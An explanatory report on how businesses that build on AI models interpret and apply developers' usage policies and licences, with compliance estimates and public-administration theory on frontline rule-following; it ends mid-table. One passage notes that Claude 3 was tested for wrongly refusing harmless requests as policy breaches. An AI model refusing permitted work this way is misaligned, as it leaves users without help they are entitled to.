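# How businesses that deploy AI models apply the developers' usage policies in practice

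## What do AI developers' usage policies ask of the businesses that build on their models?

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is an AI developer's set of binding rules for how its models may be used. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as Anthropic for Claude or OpenAI for the GPT models. Many people use these models through products that other businesses have built, such as a bank's chat assistant or a tool that sorts job applications. These businesses, called operators, pay for access to the model, add their own instructions and interface, and offer the result to end users. To get access, they must agree to follow the developer's usage policy.

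Usage policies cover an enormous range of uses in a few pages, so the operator usually has to decide what the rules mean for its product in each case. No published study seems to have observed operators doing this. The closest evidence comes from public administration, where researchers have spent decades watching caseworkers, police officers and other frontline staff apply rules they did not write, with too many cases and too little guidance. How far those findings apply to operators depends first on what the policies require.

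### From developer to end user

In a hypothetical example, a small software company builds a hiring tool on Claude, accessed through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting AI models, and sells it to employers. Recruiters upload applications, the tool ranks them, and applicants may or may not receive a reply.

A company that buys access directly from Anthropic accepts its *Commercial Terms of Service*. The version that ConductAtlas, a service that archives such documents, captured in October 2026 was dated 17 June 2025. The contract incorporates the usage policy by reference, so a company that signs up accepts both. It also makes the company answerable for its users' breaches. Anthropic may suspend the company's access if it reasonably believes that any of the company's users is breaking the policy. If someone sues Anthropic over a user's breach, the company must defend Anthropic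 and cover the judgment. These costs are exempt from the contract's cap on most damages, which is set at twelve months' fees.

The same contract requires the company to evaluate whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The company therefore decides whether a person should check the output for any use that the policy does not single out as high-risk.

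A business that uses Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock must also follow Amazon's policies, under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Anthropic ordinarily has no access to the inputs or outputs of models that Amazon hosts, except for a group of "Covered Models", whose traffic it may keep and review. Anthropic's older Bedrock terms required businesses to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep end users within its usage policy; the current contract omits that qualifier.

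When a customer buys a model through a reseller, the developer still largely sets the rules. US government agencies, for example, can order Claude through the reseller Carahsoft, but they accept a government edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* directly with Anthropic. Under those terms, an update to the usage policy does not bind an agency during its current order unless the agency buys something more or a change in the law requires the update. Two customers can therefore use the same model at the same time under different versions of the policy.

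Anthropic says its policy also binds end users of products that contain Claude, such as the recruiter, though a recruiter may well never open the document. The recruiter accepts the software company's own terms, and some operators include the developer's policy in those. SnowCoder, a small product built on Claude, tells its users that violating Anthropic's policy also violates SnowCoder's. Another small operator's *AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) commits users to Anthropic's policy "as may be updated from time to time", so they agree in advance to any later changes. xAI, the developer of Grok, puts operators in much the same position through a different legal arrangement. Its customer agreement creates no direct contract between xAI and end users, but makes the customer responsible to xAI for each of them.

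Job applicants do not agree to Anthropic's usage policy and may never use the model, but the most demanding part of the policy is meant to protect people in their position.

OpenAI's chain of terms is similar. Its *Service terms* (2026) apply alongside a services agreement and the usage policy, and its promise to cover customers against copyright claims depends partly on what their end users knew. Databricks, a data platform, has hosted a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that OpenAI has since replaced, so an operator who relied on that copy would be applying outdated rules.

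### Prohibitions, conditions and guidelines

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. Most of the changes clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). But Cornelißen (2026) warned German product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a customer or the firm's own lawyers can now hold the explicit wording against them.

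Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains three kinds of rule. The first is prohibitions that apply to every user and every use. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) counts fifteen sections of them. They cover subjects such as weapons, malware, child sexual abuse material and fraud, but also include some rules that an ordinary business could break unintentionally. For example, the hiring tool may not infer applicants' emotions from interview videos, because Anthropic bans emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons. It also may not score applicants on trustworthiness without their notice or consent.

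These rules are categorical, but operators still have to interpret them. Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent but permits analysis that they "have agreed to", so an operator has to decide whether a paragraph in an employment contract counts as agreement. Security testing is allowed if the system's owner has authorised it, and somebody has to verify that authorisation. To comply with the catch-all ban on breaking any applicable law, an operator has to know which laws apply wherever its customers are.

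Conditional requirements work differently: they permit a use if the operator does something in return. Anthropic attaches them to AI recommendations in eleven areas.

| High-risk area | Uses that trigger the requirements |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights, liability or specific legal matter; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis; changes to treatment or medication; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results; mental health care |
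| Finance | Personalised recommendations on specific investments; advice on a person's own taxes; preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Approving, denying or setting the terms of a loan; credit scores that feed such decisions |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage decisions, cancellation |
| Housing | Approving, denying or ranking applications; ending a tenancy; eviction or foreclosure |
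| Employment | Screening, ranking or rejecting candidates; hiring, promotion, shifts, pay, appraisal, discipline |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading decisive exams, multiple-choice tests excepted; professional licences; misconduct findings |
| Healthcare access | Triage and waiting-list priority; eligibility for treatment or care |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits or essential services, and the amount |
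| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative or arbitral matters; immigration, asylum and citizenship status |

Criminal justice is missing from the list because Anthropic completely prohibits using Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence anyone.

Ranking candidates falls under employment, so a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the hiring tool's recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone uses it to implement a decision. That person remains responsible for the result. Anthropic describes the reviewer as someone with the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, and with a licence where the law demands one. It does not describe the review itself, so the operator has to decide whether the recruiter must open every application near the bottom of the ranking or can look over the top twenty and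 approve the list.

A business that uses the tool must also tell applicants clearly that AI helped to produce the decision, though it need not name Claude or Anthropic. Anthropic does not specify when or where the business must say this. A line in the job advertisement or a sentence in the rejection letter might be enough, but the two are very different for an applicant who wants to contest the outcome.

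Anthropic places both duties on anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation. That description plausibly fits both the software company and the employer, and Anthropic does not divide the work between them. The software company has no recruiters, and the employer may not know that the policy exists, so the software company has to choose how to get the duties carried out. It could build the review into the product, so that no rejection goes out until someone has opened the file. Or it could write the duty into its contract with the employer, or just mention it on a help page and rely on the employer to act.

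Whether the requirements apply also depends largely on what counts as a recommendation. Anthropic excludes general information, internal summaries and drafts that are not themselves the final recommendation, and the application of a fixed rule in which the model makes no judgement about the person. A tool that ranks CVs is covered, while one that only summarises each CV seems not to be. But a summary that opens with a remark about thin experience has much of the same effect as a ranking, and the operator decides whether the requirements apply to the product.

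Anthropic waives prior review for some decisions that are entirely in the person's favour: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A reduced amount or a conditional approval does not qualify. Decisions about loans, tenancies and jobs do not qualify either, so even a tool that only advanced candidates to interview would need a reviewer.

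When Claude controls hardware that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go into a safe state if the connection drops, and its limits on speed, force or temperature must not depend on the model's output. This is the most precisely drafted part of the policy, but it exempts household devices whose worst possible outcome is "discomfort or inconvenience", and businesses have to work out what could go wrong to judge whether a device qualifies.

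The remaining rules appear under the heading "Additional Use Case Guidelines", but operators must comply with these too. Operators of consumer chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A separate support article sets further rules for products for minors. Operators are also responsible for their agents, which are systems in which the model takes actions through tools, browsers or connected software instead of only producing text. As Cornelißen put it, it is no defence that the agent acted of its own accord. Anthropic doesn't specify how operators should meet this responsibility, so they decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and what to log.

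The document contains little advice that an operator could ignore without a breach. One example is that users "should" assess the range of possible outcomes before connecting Claude to hardware, whereas the neighbouring rules use "must".

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are shorter. They state their conditions within a list of prohibitions, usually after the word "without".

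One such rule concerns professional advice. Operators that build or offer tools giving others tailored advice that requires a licence must ensure "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and nobody may imply that the AI holds credentials. The October 2025 wording, as Practice Source quoted it, named legal and medical advice as examples; the current text names none. Operators must work out which advice requires a licence, and the answer varies by country and, in the United States, by state. The rule sets no threshold for when advice counts as "tailored", and "appropriate involvement" could mean a lawyer who approves every answer or, on a generous reading, one who once approved the template.

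The other rule bars automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI defines these actions broadly, counting anything from a decision to a submitted form if it would "materially affect" someone's safety or rights, their ability to get essential services, or another interest of similar weight. It lists twelve sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, migration and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists this among the clarifications. The words "such as" introduce the areas, so an operator in an unlisted field cannot assume that it is exempt, whereas Anthropic's list of eleven areas is closed. OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about the review itself. It sets no qualification for the reviewer, has no counterpart to "meaningfully", and does not require operators to inform the person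 affected. An operator who satisfies Anthropic's review rule has very probably satisfied OpenAI's, but satisfying OpenAI's does not ensure compliance with Anthropic's.

OpenAI permits employment decisions with human review, but it also prohibits the "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on social behaviour or personal traits. The hiring tool is presumably allowed to assess whether an applicant can write software, but it might not be allowed to assess whether the applicant is conscientious or a good fit for the team, which many employers want to know. The policy does not specify where operators should draw the line between skills and personal traits.

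OpenAI also requires prior approval for "model-access intermediaries", services that give third parties direct access to its models. An application that uses a model to power its own features does not need this approval. The rule is less clear for an application that lets customers send almost any prompt to the model, so its operator has to decide whether to ask for approval.

Both developers make exceptions to their published rules. OpenAI grants them to specific partners case by case, and Anthropic may tailor restrictions in contracts with some government customers. A competitor doing something the published rules forbid may therefore have permission.

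### Other developers and open-weight licences

Anthropic and OpenAI write unusually detailed policies. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) coded the April 2024 policies of 30 developers line by line and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them and OpenAI's 46. The policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, contained 6. Klyman counted a restriction only where it appeared in a policy in near-identical language, so the total of 127 partly reflects differences in drafting. He also noted that a longer list does not make a policy stricter, because all 30 developers also ban illegal content in general terms.

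The differences between policies matter most to operators who use several models. Klyman compared developers' policies in pairs and measured the share of the 127 categories in which both named the restriction or neither did. Anthropic's policy matched that of each other developer then available on Amazon's cloud in fewer than 60% of categories. An operator who switches models there to save money therefore has to compare the policies to find out whether the new one prohibits a feature that the old one permitted.

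Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, in Klyman's sample, banned "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". As with Anthropic's tracking rule, the operator had to decide what counted as consent. Google's policy also restricted legal and financial advice. Nine smaller developers explicitly prohibited political campaigning, but Google did not.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The usage rules are in the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 included an acceptable use policy that covered crime, harassment and unqualified medical, legal and financial advice, and it required whoever used the model to indemnify Meta against third-party claims. BigScience, an international research coalition, released its BLOOM model under a Responsible AI License,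 one of a family of licences with a standard set of use restrictions; among other things, it bars automated posting online. An operator working under either licence makes the same sort of judgements as a Claude customer, such as what makes advice "unqualified" or how much human involvement stops a post from being automated, but the developer has little means of monitoring a model that runs on someone else's computer. Klyman reports a legal argument that the restrictions weaken when a licensee passes the model on, because the licensee has no duty to enforce them on the next user and the developer cannot sue that user. He expects corporate licensees to comply anyway out of legal caution, but he did not measure whether they do.

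### What the model enforces by itself

The model applies some of the rules by refusing requests. Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which govern what people do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. Developers implement model behaviour policies largely through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, they use people's ratings of sample answers to train the model to favour some responses and avoid others. Developers may also run a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's outputs and blocks some of them.

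A model's refusals match the written policy only loosely. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 wrongly treated harmless requests as breaches, and it now states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". By the same reasoning, a model's compliance does not show that the policy permits the use. An operator who tries to learn the policy by testing what the model will do will therefore get it slightly wrong.

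Operators can change the model's behaviour through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions they write that end users usually do not see. The software company might tell the model to use only job-related criteria, ignore photographs and dates of birth, or introduce itself as an AI in any chat with an applicant. Other instructions loosen a default, such as permission to discuss medication doses in a product for hospital pharmacists. The developer limits what operators can change, partly through training and partly by contract. Anthropic treats instructing the model to produce harmful outputs without prior authorisation as abuse of its platform, and OpenAI prohibits circumventing its safeguards. Operators with a legitimate need can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards in certain domains, including cybersecurity and the life sciences.

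All of this works best for rules about content. A model can decline to write malware because the request is part of its input. But it ordinarily receives no information about whether a recruiter opened the files before rejecting the bottom half of the list, or whether anyone told the applicants that AI was involved.

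## How often do operators depart from the rules?

No one seems to have published a figure for how often operators as a group break the rules. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which had to describe the problem to investors when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. Researchers have also audited small apps that people build on ChatGPT and software projects that use open-weight models. None of these counts covers the duties to review the model's output and to tell people that AI was involved.

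### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a US company can sell shares to the public, reports that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who used its products "in violation of our usage policy or commercial terms". Van Ess (2026) quotes the passage in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* and adds that Anthropic recorded the revenue from these customers "before restricting or terminating their access".

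The first public version of the filing left third-quarter revenue blank, so Van Ess applied the lower percentage, 5%, to Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and got at least $814 million. Anthropic supplied the missing figure a week later. Its nine-month revenue was $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so customers in breach brought in about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

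Companies face legal liability for misleading investors in these filings, which is a reason to take the estimate seriously. But the estimate was not designed to measure how many operators break a usage policy, and it measures that poorly.

Anthropic combines breaches of its usage policy and breaches of its commercial terms in one total, so usage policy breaches could make up most of it or only a small part. A customer that resold its access without permission, for example, might break the commercial terms even if nobody used the model for anything harmful.

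The estimate also covers all types of customer. Subscriptions brought in 21% of revenue over the nine months, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*. A subscriber who uses Claude to write scam emails counts towards the 5% to 7% but is not an operator. Neither is a company whose engineers use Claude only for internal work.

A share of revenue can also correspond to very different shares of customers. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together supplied 74% of revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average was roughly $2.2 million for a large customer and $230 for a small one. At those averages, the whole estimate could come from 750 to 1,050 large customers or from 7 to 10 million small ones. The share of customers in breach could therefore be anywhere from about 0.002% to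 about 25%, although this calculation is crude because it applies twelve-month averages to a nine-month total.

The total also appears to include everything paid by a customer who broke only one rule. If the company behind the hiring tool ran twenty permitted features and one forbidden feature that read applicants' emotions, the total would presumably include everything the company paid before Anthropic cut it off.

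Finally, Anthropic can count only the customers it has caught. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), it warned that the estimate may change as its monitoring improves and that some users may return through replacement accounts. In August and September it expanded its systems for detecting violations, so it may have missed breaches that ended before then. It also ordinarily cannot see the traffic of models that Amazon hosts, so breaches there would be hard for it to detect.

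The true share of revenue from forbidden uses could be above or below 5%, because Anthropic missed some breaches but also counted all the revenue from customers who broke its rules. The estimate still shows that paying customers broke those rules on a scale that matters to investors.

### Medical apps in the GPT Store

Custom GPTs are small apps that people build on ChatGPT by writing instructions, a name and a description. OpenAI lists them in its GPT Store. Their builders are operators in the sense used here, though many are probably closer to hobbyists than to businesses.

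For *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) searched the store in January 2026 with 171 medical keywords. They found 9,245 apps and removed the irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 6,233. They tested 1,500 of these: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 random ones from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom.

The researchers judged each app's compliance from its store listing. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, the app's name, description and suggested opening questions, along with a clause of OpenAI's policy and a scoring guide. Gemini returned a risk score that covered health consultations, scams, privacy violations and illicit activities. To set a cut-off, the researchers split the scores into two groups using k-means clustering, which groups numbers so that each lies as close as possible to its group's average. The boundary fell at 0.45, and they counted every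 app above it as non-compliant.

By this test, 49.8% of the 1,500 apps broke OpenAI's policy. The rate was 54.3% among the most-used apps, 48.0% in the middle group and 33.6% among the least-used.

The overall rate mostly reflects the popular apps, which make up two-thirds of the sample but only 16% of the collection. If the rate for apps outside the top 1,000 is between the rates for the middle and bottom groups, the rate for all 6,233 apps is between 37% and 49%.

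It is less certain how far these apps broke the policy. K-means produces two groups whenever a researcher asks for two, even if every app complies or none does. Ogundoyin and colleagues checked the cut-off against expert judgements of borderline apps, and human reviewers agreed with the automated result in about nine cases out of ten. But the reviewers used the same criteria as Gemini, so their agreement shows that Gemini applied the criteria consistently. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept those criteria.

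The researchers had to write the criteria themselves because they found OpenAI's policy vague. They could not tell, for example, whether a disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable. Every operator likewise has to decide what the rule means before applying it. OpenAI's rule at the time also depended on whether a licensed professional was appropriately involved, which a listing may not show. An app called "Instant Diagnosis AI" might well get the same score whether a cardiologist or a student runs it, and an app with a bland description could pass while giving out personal diagnoses.

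Another part of the study shows that the violation rate depends heavily on what an auditor checks. To test accuracy, the researchers asked each of the 1,500 apps a diagnostic question from a medical exam benchmark five times. They report only five apps that refused on the grounds that they could not give medical advice. Nearly all the others seem to have attempted a diagnosis, including the half whose listings had passed. Answering an exam question is different from advising a patient, and the apps' willingness to answer probably comes more from OpenAI's model than from anything the builders did. But an auditor who counted any diagnosis as a breach would have reported a rate close to 100% for the same apps.

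The share of apps that depart from the rules may also differ a lot from the share of builders who do. One builder published 690 of the 6,233 apps, and the top twenty builders published 26%. If that builder uses a standard template, 11% of the apps could be counted as compliant or not based on a single interpretation of the policy.

Ogundoyin and colleagues cite two broader efforts to audit custom GPTs. GPTracker, a project by Shen and colleagues, flagged more than 2,000 violations in the store, though that count doesn't show how common violations are. Rodríguez and colleagues proposed testing compliance by red-teaming, which means sending an app prompts designed to provoke a breach. Because this method tests what an app does, it could catch the app with the bland description, but it wouldn't show whether a doctor had checked anything.

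### How a use restriction disappears

Developers of open-weight models put their usage rules in the licence, so an auditor can check whether projects built on a model retain the rules. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects that used popular models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. To exclude projects that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked the Python code for commands that run it. This left 136,375 projects and 6,999 models.

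They then compared each model's licence with the licence of each project that used it. The two licences conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424 pairs, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, which typically restricts what people may use the model for, while the project had a permissive licence, which lets anyone use the software for any purpose.

Suppose a programmer builds a tool for drafting social media posts on BLOOM, whose licence bars people from publishing its text without clearly stating that a machine generated it. AI licences commonly require anyone who builds an application on the model to include the original terms, so that the restrictions reach the next user. But the programmer publishes the tool on GitHub under the MIT licence, which allows any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. A marketing firm finds the tool,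 reads the MIT licence and publishes the posts as if its own staff had written them. BLOOM's restriction formally remains, because the programmer had no power to cancel it, but the firm has never seen it. Under the legal argument that Klyman reports, BLOOM's developers might also be unable to sue the firm.

The programmer could easily have avoided this by using the MIT licence for the new code and including BLOOM's terms for the model. Jewitt and colleagues found that at least one compatible licence was available in 86.4% of the conflicts.

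However, the true share of projects that break a licence is probably below 35.5%. The researchers searched for code that refers to a model by its Hugging Face name. Such a project often contains no copy of the model, and anyone who runs it downloads the model from Hugging Face, which shows the original licence. A permissive licence on the project arguably covers only the programmer's own code. If so, nobody has relicensed the model, although users may still infer from the project's page that the permissive licence covers it.

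The result also depends on which rules the auditor uses to decide that two licences conflict. The rate fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules behind a European Commission licensing tool to the same stage, and to 1.1% when they used the rules from an earlier academic study. They argue that these older rules miss the restrictions in AI licences. This objection is fair, since AI licences account for most of the conflicts, but their own rules are also an interpretation that no court has tested.

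The team did a preliminary analysis of projects that use proprietary models through a developer's paid service, as Claude and GPT operators do. Of these, 81.5% also had permissive licences. This is not necessarily a breach, and it is less likely to leave people unaware of the rules, because someone who copies a project built on Claude normally needs an account to run it and has to accept the usage policy to get one.

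### Missing licence texts

Permissive licences restrict no uses, but they require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice with the work. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people meet this small requirement. They use "permissive-washing" to mean labelling a model or dataset as free to use while leaving out the documents that give the label legal force.

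In a study of 4,077 models with permissive labels, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. When a model had both, 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Far more of the applications, 74.2%, had complete licence documents for the programmers' own work.

The licences in this audit allow any use, so nobody misused a model, and the audit is only indirectly relevant to usage policies. A use restriction in an open-weight licence reaches the next user through the same sort of file as these notices. If programmers rarely pass on a notice that takes almost no effort to copy, they may well fail to pass on use restrictions too, though they might be more careful with a restriction that has real consequences.

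The audit also shows that the fault often lies with the model's publisher. A programmer cannot copy a licence text that the publisher left out, just as the recruiter in the hiring example cannot follow a policy that nobody passed on. Jewitt and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 7% to 15% of the packages in three large collections of ordinary software had incomplete licences, so the problem seems to come largely from how people share AI models.

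### Why the rates do not add up to one

| Measurement | Unit | What counts as a departure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate | Dollars of revenue | A breach of the usage policy or commercial terms that Anthropic detected | 5% to 7% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Medical apps in the GPT Store | A store listing with a risk score above the cut-off | 49.8% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Pairs of a model and a project that uses it | A project licence that conflicts with the model's | 35.5% |
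| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | Applications that use a model with complete licence documents | A missing copyright notice | 94.25% |

These percentages are shares of different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged, and even ranking them would be misleading. The GPT Store rate is many times higher than Anthropic's, but that does not mean OpenAI's operators are less compliant. One large company could account for a noticeable part of Anthropic's revenue, while in the store it would be one app among 1,500, counted the same as an app that ten people have tried.

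Enforcement also affects the two samples differently. Anthropic's estimate counts customers the company caught, while the GPT Store audit covers apps that were still listed after OpenAI's automated and human checks. Stricter enforcement could raise Anthropic's figure and lower the audit's, even if operators behaved exactly as before.

The audits are biased towards breaches that outsiders can see without the operator's help, such as a claim in a store listing or a missing licence file. A hobbyist who advertises an app that "diagnoses your symptoms" will show up in an audit, while an insurer whose staff approve the model's claim denials unread will not. Anthropic can also examine traffic, but that would not show whether the insurer's staff read the denials. No one has measured how often operators depart from the conditional requirements.

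None of the measurements separates operators who misread a rule from those who evade it. The 5% to 7% figure would include revenue from a customer who opens a new account after a ban, knowing that Anthropic objects, and from one who may not have known because they believed that a clause in an employment contract counted as consent to tracking. The builder of a medical app who relies on a disclaimer is guessing that OpenAI's policy allows this, and Ogundoyin and colleagues could not tell from the text whether it does.

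The licence audits offer weak evidence about why operators depart from the rules. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that programmers choose permissive licences out of convenience and limited awareness, and perhaps because of how the platforms are set up. A high share of the licence conflicts had an available fix, which fits that explanation, because a programmer who could comply so easily had little to gain from evasion. But the researchers worked from files and did not ask any programmers why they chose their licences. To learn the reasons, someone would have to question operators or watch them make these decisions, as researchers have long done with frontline staff in public services.

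## What happens to rules when overworked frontline staff apply them?

The best-known account of how overworked frontline staff apply rules is by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that teachers, police officers, judges and welfare staff make public policy as well as carry it out. The law may promise every defendant a fair hearing, but the policy in practice depends on how much time the court gives each case. Lipsky cites an observer of one criminal court who found that 72% of cases took a minute or less.

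Lipsky drew on observations of public agencies and on other researchers' studies of many occupations to explore whether similar working conditions produce similar behaviour in very different jobs. He considered this comparison the only way to test his approach. His evidence is mostly a large collection of examples, and he warned that his generalisations would not fit every case equally well. He returned to the argument in an expanded edition in 2010.

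### From working conditions to routines

Frontline workers have discretion partly because no instruction can cover every classroom or street fight. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce that discretion, because workers who can't apply every rule have to choose among them. Welfare regulations in the 1970s were so extensive and changed so often that staff could reliably follow only the most basic ones. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law.

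Workload affects those choices. A legal-aid lawyer in Lipsky's account might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients but work on only a dozen or so cases at a time. If the office hired a second lawyer, each would probably still have a dozen active cases, so the office would help more people without giving each client more of a lawyer's time.

Demand also tends to grow with supply. Lipsky compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, where extra lanes attracted extra drivers until the trip to New York took as long as before. A free service cannot use price to limit demand, so other things limit it, such as queues, forms or discouraging treatment. He concluded that no realistic budget increase would much improve the quality of individual treatment. He supported this strong claim mainly with examples of small improvements, such as cutting a class from thirty pupils to twenty-seven, and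 he accepted that lawyers with only four or five cases at a time would behave differently.

Vague or conflicting goals make it harder for frontline staff to decide how to use their limited time. A police officer who is supposed to both keep order and enforce the law has little guidance on whether to arrest a noisy but harmless drunk. Legislators often leave such conflicts unresolved because they could not otherwise agree on a law. PA Times' *Ambiguity and Accountability* summarises Lipsky's view that some vagueness is also useful, since no law can anticipate every situation.

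Supervisors cannot see most of the decisions that frontline staff make, so they judge staff by what they can count, and staff work to improve those counts. Police officers can meet a quota of traffic tickets in one day, or lower the serious crime figures by recording burglaries as larcenies. When one employment agency began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, the counsellors focused on the clients who were easiest to place, a practice known as creaming. Clients can do little about this, because a person who needs welfare usually has nowhere else to apply.

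Lipsky thought most frontline workers sincerely try to do a good job under these conditions. They develop routines that limit demand and save time, and they lower their idea of what the job requires. They may also come to see some clients as less deserving or beyond help, which makes it easier to accept giving those clients less.

Housing inspectors in Boston had to make more than one attempt to reach a tenant who had complained, but they could drop the case after three failed visits. Some telephoned when the tenant was unlikely to be home, or failed to keep appointments on time, so a requirement meant to protect tenants became a way to close their complaints. Staff under the same pressures tend to find similar shortcuts, and together these become the agency's policy in practice, even if nobody at headquarters chose it.

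### Boston's 1-2-3 rule

Lipsky describes a rule that failed at another Boston agency, the Boston Housing Authority. In December 1968, under pressure from the federal housing department, the authority adopted new guidelines to racially integrate its housing projects. Under the "1-2-3 rule", staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Anyone who refused the offers went back to the bottom of the waiting list.

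By design, the rule left clerks with almost nothing to decide. But many employees objected to sending applicants to projects where the applicants did not want to live. They were especially concerned about the elderly, poor white tenants whom the authority had traditionally favoured and who lived in its better projects. The staff also handled so many applications that nobody could properly check their work.

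The guidelines allowed reasonable exceptions, such as emergencies, and staff interpreted these very generously when they wanted to. They told favoured applicants how to get emergency or other priority status, and processed everyone else's applications in the ordinary way. Applications often went missing, so a clerk could help someone just by finding their file.

Some managers of individual housing projects failed to report vacancies to the central office, which would also have distorted the figures that determined where applicants could go. Others showed only the unattractive or unsafe flats to applicants they wanted to discourage. An applicant whom nobody favoured might therefore wait months because of a missing file and then see a flat that the manager hoped they would refuse.

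The integration plan failed. Overwork made the evasions hard to detect, but it does not explain why the same people benefited from them as before. Hiring more staff might have improved the records without changing whom the employees wanted to help.

Staff can also distort a reform less deliberately, because of their workload. Weatherley and Lipsky studied a Massachusetts law that promised sweeping changes in special education. They found that the ways individual school staff coped with their jobs could together constrain and distort the reform.

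### Ambiguous rules and contested rules

Vague instructions and disagreement with a policy are separate problems, though both can lead staff away from what the policy was meant to do. In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland proposed a model that classifies policies by how much vagueness and disagreement they involve, and argued that different factors matter in each kind. He wanted to reconcile the top-down approach to studying implementation, which starts with policymakers' intentions, with the approach that starts from the frontline.

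| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Administrative implementation: resources decide the outcome | Political implementation: power decides the outcome |
| High ambiguity | Experimental implementation: local conditions decide the outcome | Symbolic implementation: the strength of local coalitions decides the outcome |

Issuing gun permits is probably close to administrative implementation. If the criteria are clear and the staff accept them, success depends mainly on whether the office has enough people and information to process the applications. Teaching children to read is closer to experimental implementation. Almost everyone supports the goal, but schools differ on how to reach it, so results depend heavily on the teachers and their resources.

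The 1-2-3 rule fits the category of political implementation because it was clear and many staff opposed it. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016) explains that political power decides the outcome in such cases. In Boston, the federal government and the authority's leaders held formal power, but the clerks controlled the files.

The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, part of the US "war on poverty", is a plausible example of symbolic implementation. According to Lipsky, the people who drafted it had conflicting objectives that they could not reconcile, so they left the conflict in the law. What such a programme does in each city then depends on which local groups organise to control it.

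Ambiguity and conflict are matters of degree, and the same policy may belong in different cells in different places. The model is still useful for deciding what a clearer rule could achieve. Clearer wording can help staff who want to comply but don't know how, but staff who object to the rule may look for another way around it. Clearer wording can also create conflict if people accepted the original only because each side could read it differently.

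The same distinction probably applies to AI usage policies, though no one has tested this. An operator may not know what it means to "meaningfully review" a ranking of job applicants, or may understand but consider the review a waste of money. A more precise definition would mainly help operators who don't know what the term means.

### Moving towards, away from or against clients

Lipsky emphasised how staff protect themselves from too much work. Later researchers found that staff under pressure also do a great deal for their clients. *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies from 1981 to 2014 and classifies both kinds of behaviour. It defines coping as what workers do, while dealing with clients, to master, tolerate or reduce the demands and conflicts of the job, so complaining to a colleague afterwards does not count.

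Their classification has three families:

- Moving towards clients means adapting in the client's favour. It includes rule-bending, working overtime and, in one case, a social worker giving an unemployed client money for food.
- Moving away from clients means avoiding meaningful contact with them. Rationing belongs here, as when a police officer tells someone that the office is busy and to come back tomorrow.
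- Moving against clients means confronting them. It includes aggression and also rigid rule-following, such as sending every pupil caught with a phone straight to the school office.

Following a rule to the letter can therefore be as much a response to pressure as bending it.

Creaming is harder to classify because a counsellor who concentrates on the easiest clients moves towards them and away from everyone else. Rule-bending can have the same double effect when clients compete for something scarce. The Boston clerks who found a favoured applicant's file moved towards that person but also pushed others down the waiting list. The classification describes how a worker treats one client, so it can easily miss the effect on clients who aren't present.

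Tummers (2015), in *Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances*, reports how common each family was in the reviewed studies, by profession.

| Profession | Towards clients | Away from clients | Against clients |
|---|---|---|---|
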